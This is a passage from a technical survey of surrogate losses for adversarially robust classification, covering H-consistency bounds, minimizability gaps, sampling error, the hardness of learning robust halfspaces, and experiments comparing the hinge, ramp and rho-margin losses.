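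The inequality also shows how quickly the problem shrinks as the limits on the weights grow. Multiplying all the available scores by c leaves the classifiers unchanged and replaces κ with the probability that h* is robustly correct with an original margin below ρ/c. If that probability is at most proportional to ρ/c, multiplying the scores by 10 cuts this upper bound on the extra term to a tenth.

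A second simulation by Awasthi and colleagues shows how narrow the usable range of ρ can be. The examples labelled +1 and −1 lie on vertical line segments at horizontal coordinates 0.109 and −0.109, respectively, and γ = 0.1. The horizontal direction w = (1, 0) classifies every example robustly, but its margin exceeds γ by only 0.009. The hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses led to directions 76° to 78° away from it, with robust risks of 0.07 to 0.08. A ρ-margin loss at the unaltered input, with ρ slightly above γ, recovered the horizontal direction and had zero surrogate risk there. Its ρ must therefore have been between 0.1 and 0.109.

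A small κ is sufficient for surrogate minimisers to be robust, but not necessary. In the two-point example with ρ = 0.15, both worst-case margins of h(x) = x are below ρ, so κ = 1 and the inequality gives no guarantee, yet every surrogate minimiser is robust. This is possible because κ measures how far the surrogate loss of h* lies above its robust loss, while the outcome depends on whether some function less robust than h* has a lower surrogate risk.

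A full answer for bounded classes would be a condition on the data, the weight limits and ρ that holds exactly when the surrogate's minimisers are also robust minimisers. The calculation above gives such a condition for two inputs on a line, ρ < 0.2W when B = 1 and ρ is at most 1. No comparable condition is known for general distributions, even for linear functions. Checking κ on real data would be a smaller step, but it requires a classifier close to the best in the class and that classifier's exact worst-case margins, which are easy to compute for a linear function and hard for a network.

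## What the minimizability gap leaves unproved

When the weights are limited, the H-consistency bounds keep their gap terms, and training cannot reduce them. Suppose that training finds the exact minimum of the surrogate risk in H. If the bound is linear with factor F, it then guarantees only that

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ F·M_Φ̃(H) − M_γ(H).

If the right-hand side of the bound is zero, a perfectly trained classifier has the lowest robust risk in its class. If it is 0.4, the bound guarantees only that the classifier's robust risk is within 40 percentage points of that minimum.

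### How the attacker creates a gap

The robust gap is usually positive even when H contains all measurable functions. The best conditional robust risk at an input is the same as without an attacker, so Zhong writes this gap as

M_γ(all) = R_γ(all) − E_x[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

The average on the right is the ordinary Bayes error, the lowest error possible without an attacker. The gap is therefore how much the attacker raises the lowest achievable error. Frank and Niles-Weed note that we cannot find the lowest robust risk by minimising separately at each input, because the attacker can change nearby inputs into the same input.

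The gap equals the average robust regret of a classifier with the lowest robust risk. That regret is at least 1/2 at every input close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to change the classifier's sign, so the gap is at least half the share of such inputs. In the earlier example with two Gaussians, 17.5 per cent of the inputs lie within γ = 0.25 of the best threshold, so the gap is at least 0.087. Its actual value is 0.093.

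### What a zero gap requires

For the ρ-margin loss and a linear class with B ≥ ρ, the best conditional surrogate risk at each input is also min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The surrogate's minimizability gap is therefore the lowest surrogate risk in the class minus the ordinary Bayes error, which is the lowest error possible without an attacker. The gap is zero only if functions in the class can bring the surrogate risk under attack arbitrarily close to that error.

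This is a strong condition. The functions in the sequence must predict the more likely label at almost every input, and they must do so with a worst-case margin close to ρ or more. Take one input where +1 is more likely and another where −1 is. The score has to be about ρ or higher on the whole ball around the first and about −ρ or lower on the whole ball around the second. A linear function in the class changes by at most W per unit of distance, so the two inputs must be at least

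2γ + 2ρ/W

apart. With γ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and W = 10, the distance is 0.4. With W = 1 it is 2.2, which is more than the diameter of the unit ball. The gap can then be zero only if the same label is at least as likely as the other at almost every input, in which case a constant function is already optimal. For one-hidden-layer networks, ΛW replaces W.

A bound can still be useful when the surrogate's gap is positive, because the robust gap is subtracted from it. With B ≥ ρ, the factor F is 1 and both gaps contain the same ordinary Bayes error, which cancels. The remainder is

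R_Φ̃(H) − R_γ(H),

the difference between the lowest surrogate risk and the lowest robust risk that appeared in the previous section.

### Certain labels that become a coin toss

A two-point example shows how much it matters whether the gaps cancel. The distribution puts probability 1/2 on the input 0.05 with label +1 and probability 1/2 on the input −0.05 with label −1. Let γ = 0.1 and W = B = ρ = 1. Each input determines its label, so Massart's noise condition holds with β = 1/2, the largest possible value.

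The attacker can move either input to 0. Any score at 0 is wrong for at least one of the two labels, so no function has a robust risk below 0.5. The constant function 1 attains this value.

Now consider the supremum-based hinge loss. Let s be the score of h at 0. The worst-case margins at the two inputs are at most s and −s, so the surrogate risk is at least

½·max(0, 1 − s) + ½·max(0, 1 + s) ≥ 1.

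The zero function has a surrogate risk of exactly 1 and is therefore a minimiser. Its robust risk is also 1, which is 0.5 above the optimum. The treatment of ties again makes little difference, because the function 0.01x has a robust risk of 1 under either convention and a hinge risk of only 1.0005.

| Loss | Lowest risk in the class | Average of the best conditional risks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
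| Robust zero-one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supremum-based hinge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supremum-based ρ-margin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 1/2 and B = 1, the factor in Zhong's hinge bound is 1. The remainder is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the excess robust risk of the zero function, so the bound cannot be improved for this distribution. But it is uninformative, because no classifier has an excess robust risk above 0.5 here.

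For the ρ-margin loss, the two gaps are equal and the remainder is zero. Every minimiser of that loss therefore has the lowest possible robust risk. The zero function is not a minimiser, because its ρ-margin risk is 1.

### Noise before and after the attack

Massart's condition does not help the hinge loss here because it applies to the data before the attack. An optimal attack moves both inputs to 0, where the two labels are equally likely, and convex losses fail in that situation.

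*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* describes a function η̂ and interprets it as the probability of the label +1 under an optimal attack. Predicting +1 wherever η̂ exceeds 1/2 minimizes the robust risk, and so does predicting +1 wherever η̂ is at least 1/2. In the example, η̂ equals 1/2 from −0.05 to 0.05, a stretch the attacker can reach from both inputs. A classifier that predicts the same label throughout this stretch can be optimal, whether that label is +1 or −1, but one that predicts +1 on part of it and −1 on the rest fails at both inputs. The hinge loss does not reliably rule out such a classifier, because the classifier's surrogate risk can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

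A slight imbalance between the labels changes the outcome. Let the input 0.05 have probability p > 1/2, so that the label at 0 after the attack is +1 with probability p. The lowest hinge risk falls to 2(1 − p), and only functions that robustly predict +1 at 0.05 attain it. These functions also have the lowest possible robust risk, 1 − p. The labels before the attack are still certain and the factor in Zhong's bound is still 1, but the remainder is 2(1 − p) − (1 − p) = 1 − p.

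The table compares this remainder with the excess robust risk of an exact hinge minimiser. The last column gives the factor in Frank's bound, which has no gap terms. That bound compares a classifier with all measurable functions, but it also applies within the linear class here, because the constant function 1 attains the lowest hinge risk and the lowest robust risk over all functions.

| p | Excess allowed by the bound with gaps | Largest actual excess of a minimiser | Factor in Frank's bound |
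|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 131 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 13.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.2 |

The remainder hardly changes between p = 0.50 and p = 0.51, although the hinge loss fails in the first case and succeeds in the second. A large remainder is therefore not evidence that a surrogate fails. But near p = 1/2, the hinge loss succeeds only with very accurate training. At p = 0.51, the zero function's hinge risk is only 0.02 above the minimum, while its robust risk is 0.51 above the minimum. The ratio of these gaps, 25.5, is the factor that Zhong's bound would have if Massart's condition held with β = 0.01.

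The same thing happens with inputs spread over an interval. In a distribution from *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, inputs within 1/4 of the origin have label −1 and density 1/5, and inputs between 1/4 and 1 from the origin have label +1 and density 3/5. The attacker can move each input by at most γ = 1/8. An optimal attack moves the −1 inputs outward by 1/8 and the +1 inputs inward by 1/8. The two groups then overlap between 1/8 and 3/8 from the origin, where the label +1 has probability 3/4.

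The attack makes certain labels noisy, but the noise stays bounded. In the linear class with W = B = 1, the constant function 1 has the lowest hinge risk, 0.2, and the lowest robust risk, 0.1. The bound with gaps leaves a remainder of 0.1 even as the excess hinge risk tends to zero. Frank's bound limits the excess robust risk to 5.2 times the excess hinge risk, so both tend to zero together. Frank's bound is stronger once the excess hinge risk is below about 0.024.

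For a convex loss, then, the noise has to be bounded after the attack, not before it. Frank notes that the attacked labels are free of noise when the lowest robust risk is zero, but leaves open which conditions on the original data guarantee a weaker bound. For some restricted classes, bounding the noise after the attack is still not enough. In the earlier 0.6/0.4 example, the attacker could not bring the two inputs together, but the ρ-margin loss still had a non-robust minimiser because the weights were limited.

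### The defence of bounds with gaps

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, give the fullest defence of the gap terms. They accept that the terms stay constant during training but think this reflects a real limit, because driving the surrogate's excess risk to zero in a restricted class does not generally drive the excess error to zero, even for linear models without an attacker. The examples above support them at p = 1/2, where any valid bound for the hinge loss must allow an excess of 0.5.

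They also argue that every bound relating two excess risks needs gaps. If a concave function Γ gives such a bound for every distribution concentrated on a single input, then Γ also relates the regrets at each input, and averaging them yields the usual bound with gaps. This shows that a bound without gaps implies one with gaps, but it doesn't rule out a bound without gaps. As the previous section showed, the ρ-margin loss has a bound without gaps on every scale-closed class of continuous functions.

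Another part of the defence is that the gap never exceeds the approximation error and is often smaller. For losses that depend only on the score at the input itself, Mao and colleagues prove that

gap = approximation error − average difference between the best conditional risks in H and over all functions.

Suppose the loss is exponential, e^(−t), the input determines the label, and the class's scores can take any value between −Λ and Λ at each input. The minimizability gap is then smaller than the approximation error by e^(−Λ), which is about 0.135 when Λ = 2. For the ordinary zero-one loss, the two are equal whenever the class can predict either label at every input. In that case, a bound with gaps has the same left-hand side as a bound with approximation errors, and its right-hand side is never larger. Mao and colleagues conclude that bounds for all measurable functions are generally inferior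 when the learner uses a restricted class.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* repeated this defence in 2025 and added that H-consistency bounds give better finite-sample guarantees. But the argument does not apply to adversarial losses, which depend on the scores throughout the attacker's ball. In the example with inputs at ±0.05, the approximation errors of all three losses are zero, since the linear class attains the lowest risks over all functions, yet the minimizability gaps are 0.5 and 1. The ranking of the two kinds of bound can also reverse. In the table, this happens for p = 0.51 and above when training comes close enough to the minimum.

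Enlarging the class has less effect under attack for the same reason. Mao and colleagues show that, without an attacker, when the labels are certain and some function attains the lowest surrogate risk, the gap is zero exactly when that function has the best available loss at almost every input. A linear function passed through a steep sigmoid comes close to this if a hyperplane separates the labels. Under attack, no function can do so with inputs at ±0.05, because the attacker's balls overlap. For the ρ-margin loss with B ≥ ρ, the surrogate's gap in any class is at least M_γ(all), the amount by which the attacker raises the lowest achievable error.

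### Using gaps to compare losses

The strongest practical argument for the gaps is that they can help distinguish between losses whose bounds otherwise look alike. In ordinary binary classification, Mao and colleagues prove that convex losses with a non-zero slope and positive curvature at zero all have bounds that grow like a square root near zero, if the class can produce every score at each input. They prove similar results for many multiclass losses. Since the rate is the same, the constants and the gaps determine which loss has the better guarantee.

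A square root also enlarges small gaps. For the logistic loss with the natural logarithm, whose bound has the factor √2, a gap of 0.01 adds about 0.14 to the remainder even after perfect training.

Mao and colleagues apply this to a family of multiclass losses with a parameter τ, in which τ = 1 is the logistic loss. When labels are deterministic, their upper limit on the gap falls as τ rises. But for τ between 1 and 2, the H-consistency bound for n classes contains the factor √(n^(τ−1)). With 100 classes, moving from τ = 1 to τ = 1.5 multiplies the bound by about 3.2, before accounting for any change in the gap. They favour the logistic loss when the gaps are small, and suggest that this partly explains its popularity.

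*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared losses by their gaps. It also introduced smooth losses for adversarial training and proved H-consistency bounds for them. But the comparisons across τ concern ordinary classification, and they rank upper bounds on the gaps instead of measured values. The ranking can be wrong if one upper bound is looser than another.

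Later refinements have changed the function Γ more than the gaps. Both gaps remain in the variable-factor bounds of *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*. The tightness proofs for those bounds and for the adversarial bounds both use a single input, where the gaps are zero. They therefore show that the factors cannot be smaller but leave open whether the gap terms could be.

### Measuring the gaps

Zhong describes the gap as a quantity that we "cannot hope to estimate or minimize". The difficulty is the average of the best conditional risks, which depends on the unknown label probabilities. For some losses and data, though, that average is known. If the labels are certain and B ≥ 1, the best conditional hinge risk is zero at every input, and the hinge gap is simply the lowest hinge risk in the class. For a linear function, the supremum-based hinge loss is

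max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + γ‖w‖_q),

which is convex in w and b. Standard optimisation methods can therefore find its minimum on a data set. For a neural network they generally cannot, but the certified surrogate risk of any network in the class gives an upper limit.

The remainder also contains the lowest robust risk in the class. Pairs of examples with opposite labels that are at most 2γ apart give a lower bound on this risk, because the attacker can move both members of a pair to the same point, where every function is wrong for one of them. If 1,000 examples contain 30 disjoint pairs of this kind, no function has a robust error below 3 per cent on that data set. This bound ignores the restrictions on the class, so it may be far too low when close pairs are rare, as they can be in high dimensions.

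Given a lower bound L on the lowest robust risk, we can judge a trained classifier h without the surrogate. Its excess robust risk is at most R_γ(h) − L, so an upper bound on R_γ(h) is enough to bound the excess. Estimates of the gaps would be more useful for choosing a loss before training. When labels are deterministic and B ≥ 1, the hinge loss and the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 both have a factor of 1, so their remainders differ only by the difference between their lowest surrogate risks. The ρ-margin loss never exceeds the hinge loss, so its remainder is never larger. Measurements on real data would show whether the difference is large enough to justify using the ρ-margin loss, which is harder to optimise.

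If the hinge remainder were close to zero, the dispute over the gaps would matter little for that data set. A large remainder would not settle the dispute, because it could come from a case like p = 0.50 or one like p = 0.60. To tell these cases apart, we would also need to estimate the label probabilities after an optimal attack.

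## From the bound to a trained classifier

An H-consistency bound relates two risks over the whole data distribution. A classifier is trained on a finite sample, and the optimiser may stop short of the minimum. The resulting estimation and optimisation errors both add to the excess surrogate risk, and the factor in the bound multiplies them.

### Adding the sampling error

Suppose we train on N independent examples. Let ĥ be the classifier that training returns, and let ε be the amount by which its average surrogate loss on the sample exceeds the lowest average in H. The ρ-margin loss lies between 0 and 1, so by a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average of every h in H is within

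2·Rad + √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of its true risk. Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. To compute it, give each example a random sign, multiply its loss by that sign, and find the highest average that any h in H can reach. Rad is the expected value of this maximum.

Using the theorem once for ĥ and once for a nearly optimal function in H doubles the error. The bound for the linear class then becomes

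R_γ(ĥ) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ (ρ / min(B, ρ)) · [M_Φ̃(H) + ε + 4·Rad + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))].

Zhong states a guarantee of this form for multiclass losses without an attacker, assuming that training finds the exact minimum on the sample (ε = 0). The same derivation works here.

Rad depends on the margin parameter ρ through the slope of the loss. The ρ-margin loss changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of margin, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma the complexity of the losses is at most 1/ρ times the complexity of the worst-case margins. The general margin bound in Awasthi and colleagues' 2020 paper on adversarial learning guarantees also multiplies the complexity of the losses by 1/ρ, but the factor should enter only once, in the step from losses to margins.

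### The complexity of linear classes

For linear functions without a bias, the same paper shows that the attacker adds at most

(γW / (2√N)) · max(1, d^(1 − 1/p − 1/s))

to the complexity of the margins. Here d is the input dimension, the attack has size at most γ in the ℓ_p norm, and the weights have size at most W in the ℓ_s norm. The linear class in the H-consistency bounds limits the weights in the dual norm, s = q, so the exponent is zero and the dimension drops out. With a Euclidean attack and inputs in the unit ball, the complexity is at most

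(W + B + γW/2) / √N,

where the bias contributes B/√N. For γ = 0.1, the attacker's share is only a twentieth of the share of the weights.

Other limits on the weights can make the bound depend on the dimension d. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to γ and the weights have a Euclidean limit, the attacker's term grows with √d, which makes it 28 times larger for a 784-pixel image. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved upper and lower bounds for this kind of attack that match up to a constant, so a better proof cannot remove the dependence on dimension. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights, which is the dual norm for this attack, does remove it. In their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, penalising that sum reduced the gap between robust error on the training data and on new data.

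### What a small ρ costs in data

If ρ is larger than B, the factor in the bound is ρ/B and the slope is 1/ρ, so their product is 1/B and the complexity term does not depend on ρ. If ρ is smaller than B, the factor is 1 and halving ρ doubles the complexity term. Based on sampling error alone, ρ = B is therefore the preferred choice, but a smaller ρ may be necessary to reduce the surrogate's minimizability gap.

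The earlier example with two unequal inputs shows the conflict. The input is 0.2 (label +1) with probability 0.6 and −0.2 (label −1) with probability 0.4, and we take γ = 0.1 and W = B = 1. The table gives the excess robust risk that the bound allows, with 95 per cent confidence, if training finds the exact minimum on its sample. The complexity is 2.05/√N, the general figure for inputs in the unit ball.

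| ρ | Unlimited data | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 examples, ρ = 1 has the best guarantee, although its minimiser misclassifies the second input. With a million examples the order reverses.

Far fewer examples are enough in this case. Twenty examples almost certainly include both inputs, and with ρ = 0.1 any function with zero loss on them is robust at both. The bound is loose because it must hold for every distribution on the unit ball.

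### The complexity of shallow networks

The number of hidden units has no effect on the factor ρ / min(ΛB, ρ) for networks, but it does affect the sampling error. For networks without a bias and with weights limited in the dual norm, the 2020 paper bounds the complexity of the worst-case margins by

(ΛW(1 + γ) / √N) · (1 + √(d(n + 1) ln 36)),

where n is the number of hidden units. Take 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, Λ = W = ρ = 1 and γ = 0.1. The complexity is then at most about 587/√N, and bringing the term 4·Rad below 0.1 takes some 550 million examples. Awasthi and colleagues call the dependence on n "problematic".

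They also give a version that depends on the number of patterns of active and inactive hidden units that the worst perturbations produce, instead of on d and n. Under certain assumptions, they bound the number of distinct patterns in a sample by n to a power of order 1/γ². For γ = 0.1 that power is of order 100, so the result is not yet a usable guarantee, though it offers a direction for research.

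Yin and colleagues instead bound the sampling error of a certified relaxation, which is never lower than the true worst-case loss. If the first layer has a suitable ℓ_1 limit, their bound depends on the dimension only logarithmically. The bound controls the certified risk, so the slack in the relaxation must also be small.

Sampling error under attack is also a problem in practice. Yin and colleagues cite a deep network, trained on CIFAR-10 with Madry and colleagues' method, that had about 96 per cent robust accuracy on its training data but 47 per cent on test data.

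### Minimising a loss with flat regions

The bound also contains ε, the optimiser's error. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed expect minimising the ρ-margin risk to be an effective way to reduce the robust risk. They reason that any reduction in the excess ρ-margin risk lowers an upper bound on the excess robust risk by the same amount. However, this upper bound falls only if an algorithm first reduces the excess ρ-margin risk.

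The ρ-margin loss has a nonzero gradient only for examples with worst-case margins between 0 and ρ, and there may be none. In the two-input example with ρ = 0.1, the function x has zero loss. But if gradient descent starts from x + 0.9, the minimiser of the supremum-based hinge loss, the worst-case margins are 1.0 at the first input and −0.8 at the second. The ρ-margin loss is flat at both, so the robust risk stays at 0.4.

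Starting from a different function would solve this small problem. In high dimensions, no known method of choosing a starting function works for every distribution, and there are reasons to think no efficient one exists.

### When robust linear classifiers are learnable

Computer scientists usually study this question for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers judged only by the sign of their score. The hardest version is agnostic learning, in which the labels may be arbitrary and the learner must come close to the lowest robust risk of any halfspace. Known hardness results make this version intractable for ℓ_p attacks with p ≥ 2, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) note in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*.

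The ρ-margin loss is also hard to minimise. Over all linear functions with unlimited weights, the excess robust risk is at most the excess ρ-margin risk, so an efficient algorithm that brought the excess ρ-margin risk close to zero for every distribution would solve the intractable problem. The same is true of any surrogate with a comparable bound and no gap terms. We can minimise the hinge loss efficiently for linear functions, so under standard complexity assumptions it cannot have such a bound, even without a counterexample. With limited weights, the argument does not apply directly, because a small excess surrogate risk need not imply a small excess robust risk.

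Diakonikolas and colleagues make the problem easier in two ways. The learned halfspace only has to withstand attacks of size (1 − ν)γ, and its error may exceed the optimum by a constant factor, such as 1.1. Their algorithm uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace classifies all of them with margin γ. It works as follows:

- Run the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first.
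- Find the training examples on which the resulting halfspace is wrong or not robust enough.
- Add one of these to the list at random and repeat, up to M times, with an even chance of stopping at each round.

If the current halfspace is still too inaccurate, there is a reasonable chance that the best halfspace robustly classifies the added example. The learner can make at most M mistakes on such examples, so a run succeeds if it adds only these and does not stop while the halfspace is still too inaccurate. A run can fail to meet these conditions, so the algorithm repeats the procedure many times and keeps the best halfspace it finds.

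For a Euclidean attack, M is of order 1/(ν²γ²), which is 10,000 for ν = γ = 0.1. A single run is only guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 0.025 to the power M + 1, so guaranteeing a likely success would take more repetitions than any computer could run. The algorithm is still close to the best possible for learners that must return a halfspace. For attacks on every coordinate, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, assuming that even approximate versions of a standard logical satisfiability problem take exponential time. Their earlier paper, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), gives the lower bound for a fixed, finite p.

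Restricting the label noise makes the problem much easier. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, first assume that some halfspace has zero robust risk. The weight vectors that are robustly correct on every training example then form a convex set, and the ellipsoid method finds such a vector in polynomial time. The method needs an efficient way to test whether the attacker can reach a given point and, if not, to find a hyperplane that separates it from the reachable points. The attack need not be defined by a norm, so the result also covers attacks such as image rotations when such a test is available.

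A convex loss can work on data like these if larger weights are allowed. In Awasthi and colleagues' simulation with two line segments, the hinge loss failed because the weights had length 1, which gave the robust horizontal classifier a worst-case margin of only 0.009. Multiplying its weights by 112 raises that margin above 1, so the supremum-based hinge loss is zero on every example and convex optimisation can find a robust classifier.

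Montasser and colleagues also allow random classification noise, which flips each label with the same probability η < 1/2. If some halfspace is robustly correct on the labels before flipping, they can learn a halfspace with robust risk at most η plus any chosen tolerance, in polynomial time and for any ℓ_p attack. This setting satisfies Massart's condition with β = 1/2 − η, but it is much more restrictive because the noise rate must be the same everywhere and the clean labels must be robustly separable.

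| Labels | Attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Some halfspace is robustly correct on all | Convex, with an efficient separation test | Polynomial |
| The same, then flipped with equal probability | Any ℓ_p norm | Polynomial |
| Arbitrary | ℓ_p, with p ≥ 2 fixed and finite | Exponential in 1/γ², for the relaxed goal |
| Arbitrary | ℓ_∞ | d to a power of order 1/γ², for the relaxed goal |

The number of examples is not the obstacle in any of these cases. Montasser and colleagues cite a proof that the VC dimension of the robust loss for halfspaces is at most d + 1, the same as without an attacker. A sample of order d/τ² is therefore enough to estimate every halfspace's robust risk to within τ. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis that includes the result on random noise, still describes the computational side of robust learning as less well understood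 than the statistical side.

### Splitting the loss into convex parts

Worst-case hardness does not rule out methods that work on ordinary data. One candidate is difference-of-convex programming, which suits the ρ-margin loss because

Φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t/ρ) − max(0, −t/ρ).

For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin is concave in the weights and bias, so both terms are convex in them. The method replaces the second term by its tangent at the current weights, minimises the resulting convex function, and repeats. The tangent never lies above the term it replaces, so the ρ-margin risk on the sample cannot rise from one step to the next.

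If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to γ, each step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. *Difference of Convex (DC) approach for neural network approximation with uniform loss* (2026) derives similar linear programs to minimise the largest approximation error of ReLU networks. It also cites earlier work that used the method to compute adversarial attacks.

The method can still stop at a poor solution. In the two-input example, x + 0.9 minimises the convex function constructed at x + 0.9, so the method may stop there with a robust risk of 0.4.

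*Stochastic Difference-of-Convex Optimization with Momentum* (2025) describes how to split a smooth loss, such as the sigmoid, into a difference of convex functions by adding and subtracting a large enough quadratic. In one of its examples, a fairness problem, a second model acts as the adversary. The paper's guarantees hold only while that adversary stays fixed, so they do not cover training both models together. Robust training of a linear classifier avoids this difficulty because the attacker's best response has a formula. For a network, the best response changes with the weights in a complicated way, and the convex split is no longer available.

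### What the simulations test

The 2022 paper on H-consistency bounds illustrates its adversarial results with the simulation described earlier, which Zhong repeats. The classifier is always −5x, and 7/8 of the inputs lie in a cluster just inside γ = 0.1. The cluster follows a normal distribution with mean 0.1 − σ and standard deviation σ, cut off above its mean. The simulation estimates the risks from ten million samples.

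On the attacked cluster, the robust loss is 1 and the hinge loss is 1 plus an amount that shrinks with σ. At σ = 0.01, the hinge risk is about 0.95 and the robust risk is 0.875. As σ goes to 0, the inequality R_γ(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h) becomes an equality for this classifier.

The simulation involves no training. A learner that minimised the hinge or ρ-margin loss would not choose −5x, because −5x − 2.5 has zero loss on almost every example when σ is small. The simulation confirms that one hypothesis can attain the bound but does not test whether an optimiser finds a good hypothesis or how many examples it needs.

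### Experiments with trained models

Few experiments train a linear or shallow model on the supremum-based ρ-margin loss and compare it with hinge or logistic training. The segments simulation comes close, since Awasthi and colleagues also used it to plot robust error against sample size. The error fell to its minimum with the ρ-margin loss but not with the ramp loss. But the model had only one free parameter, the angle of w, so the simulation avoided the optimisation problem that makes the loss difficult in practice.

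Bao and colleagues trained linear models by gradient descent, rescaling the parameters to length 1 after every step. They compared four losses on nine MNIST tasks, each of which was to tell 0 from another digit, with 50 trials per task and γ = 0.1. The following figures are averages of their published results over the nine tasks.

| Loss | Average robust error | Tasks with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
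| Ramp | 10.3% | 5, and 1 tie |
| Hinge | 11.4% | 2, and 1 tie |
| Sigmoid | 13.0% | 1 |
| Logistic | 28.6% | 0 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the non-convex losses, especially the ramp loss, do better. The averages support this only for the ramp loss. The hinge loss had a lower error than the sigmoid loss on seven of the nine tasks, although the sigmoid loss is calibrated and the hinge loss is not. Convexity also does not explain the ranking, since the hinge and logistic losses are both convex but performed very differently.

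The ramp loss in this experiment approximates the ρ-margin loss poorly. With its shift of 0.5, it falls linearly from margin −0.5 to margin 1.5, so it has a nonzero slope at many misclassified points. The hinge loss is also linear between −0.5 and 1. The two losses differ mainly on badly misclassified examples, which may be why their results are so close.

Bao and colleagues attribute the hinge loss's mixed results on synthetic data to how quickly the label probability changes across the decision boundary. They suggest the loss may work reasonably well when there is little noise near the boundary.

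The evidence is stronger for some smooth adversarial losses that have their own H-consistency bounds. Zhong used them to train neural networks on multiclass problems, and in every setting tested these networks had higher accuracy, both with and without an attack, than networks trained with TRADES, a leading robust training method. The result shows that work on H-consistency can lead to practical methods, but it provides little evidence about the ρ-margin loss, because the losses Zhong used are smooth variants of a family that includes the logistic loss.

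Linear classifiers would allow a direct test because their worst-case margins are easy to compute. An experiment could train them with the hinge and ρ-margin losses on the same data, using several starting points and values of ρ, and vary the label noise near the boundary. In two or three dimensions, an exhaustive search could also find the true minimum of each loss. Comparing the classifier at that minimum with the trained one would show how much of the remaining robust error comes from the loss and how much from the optimiser.
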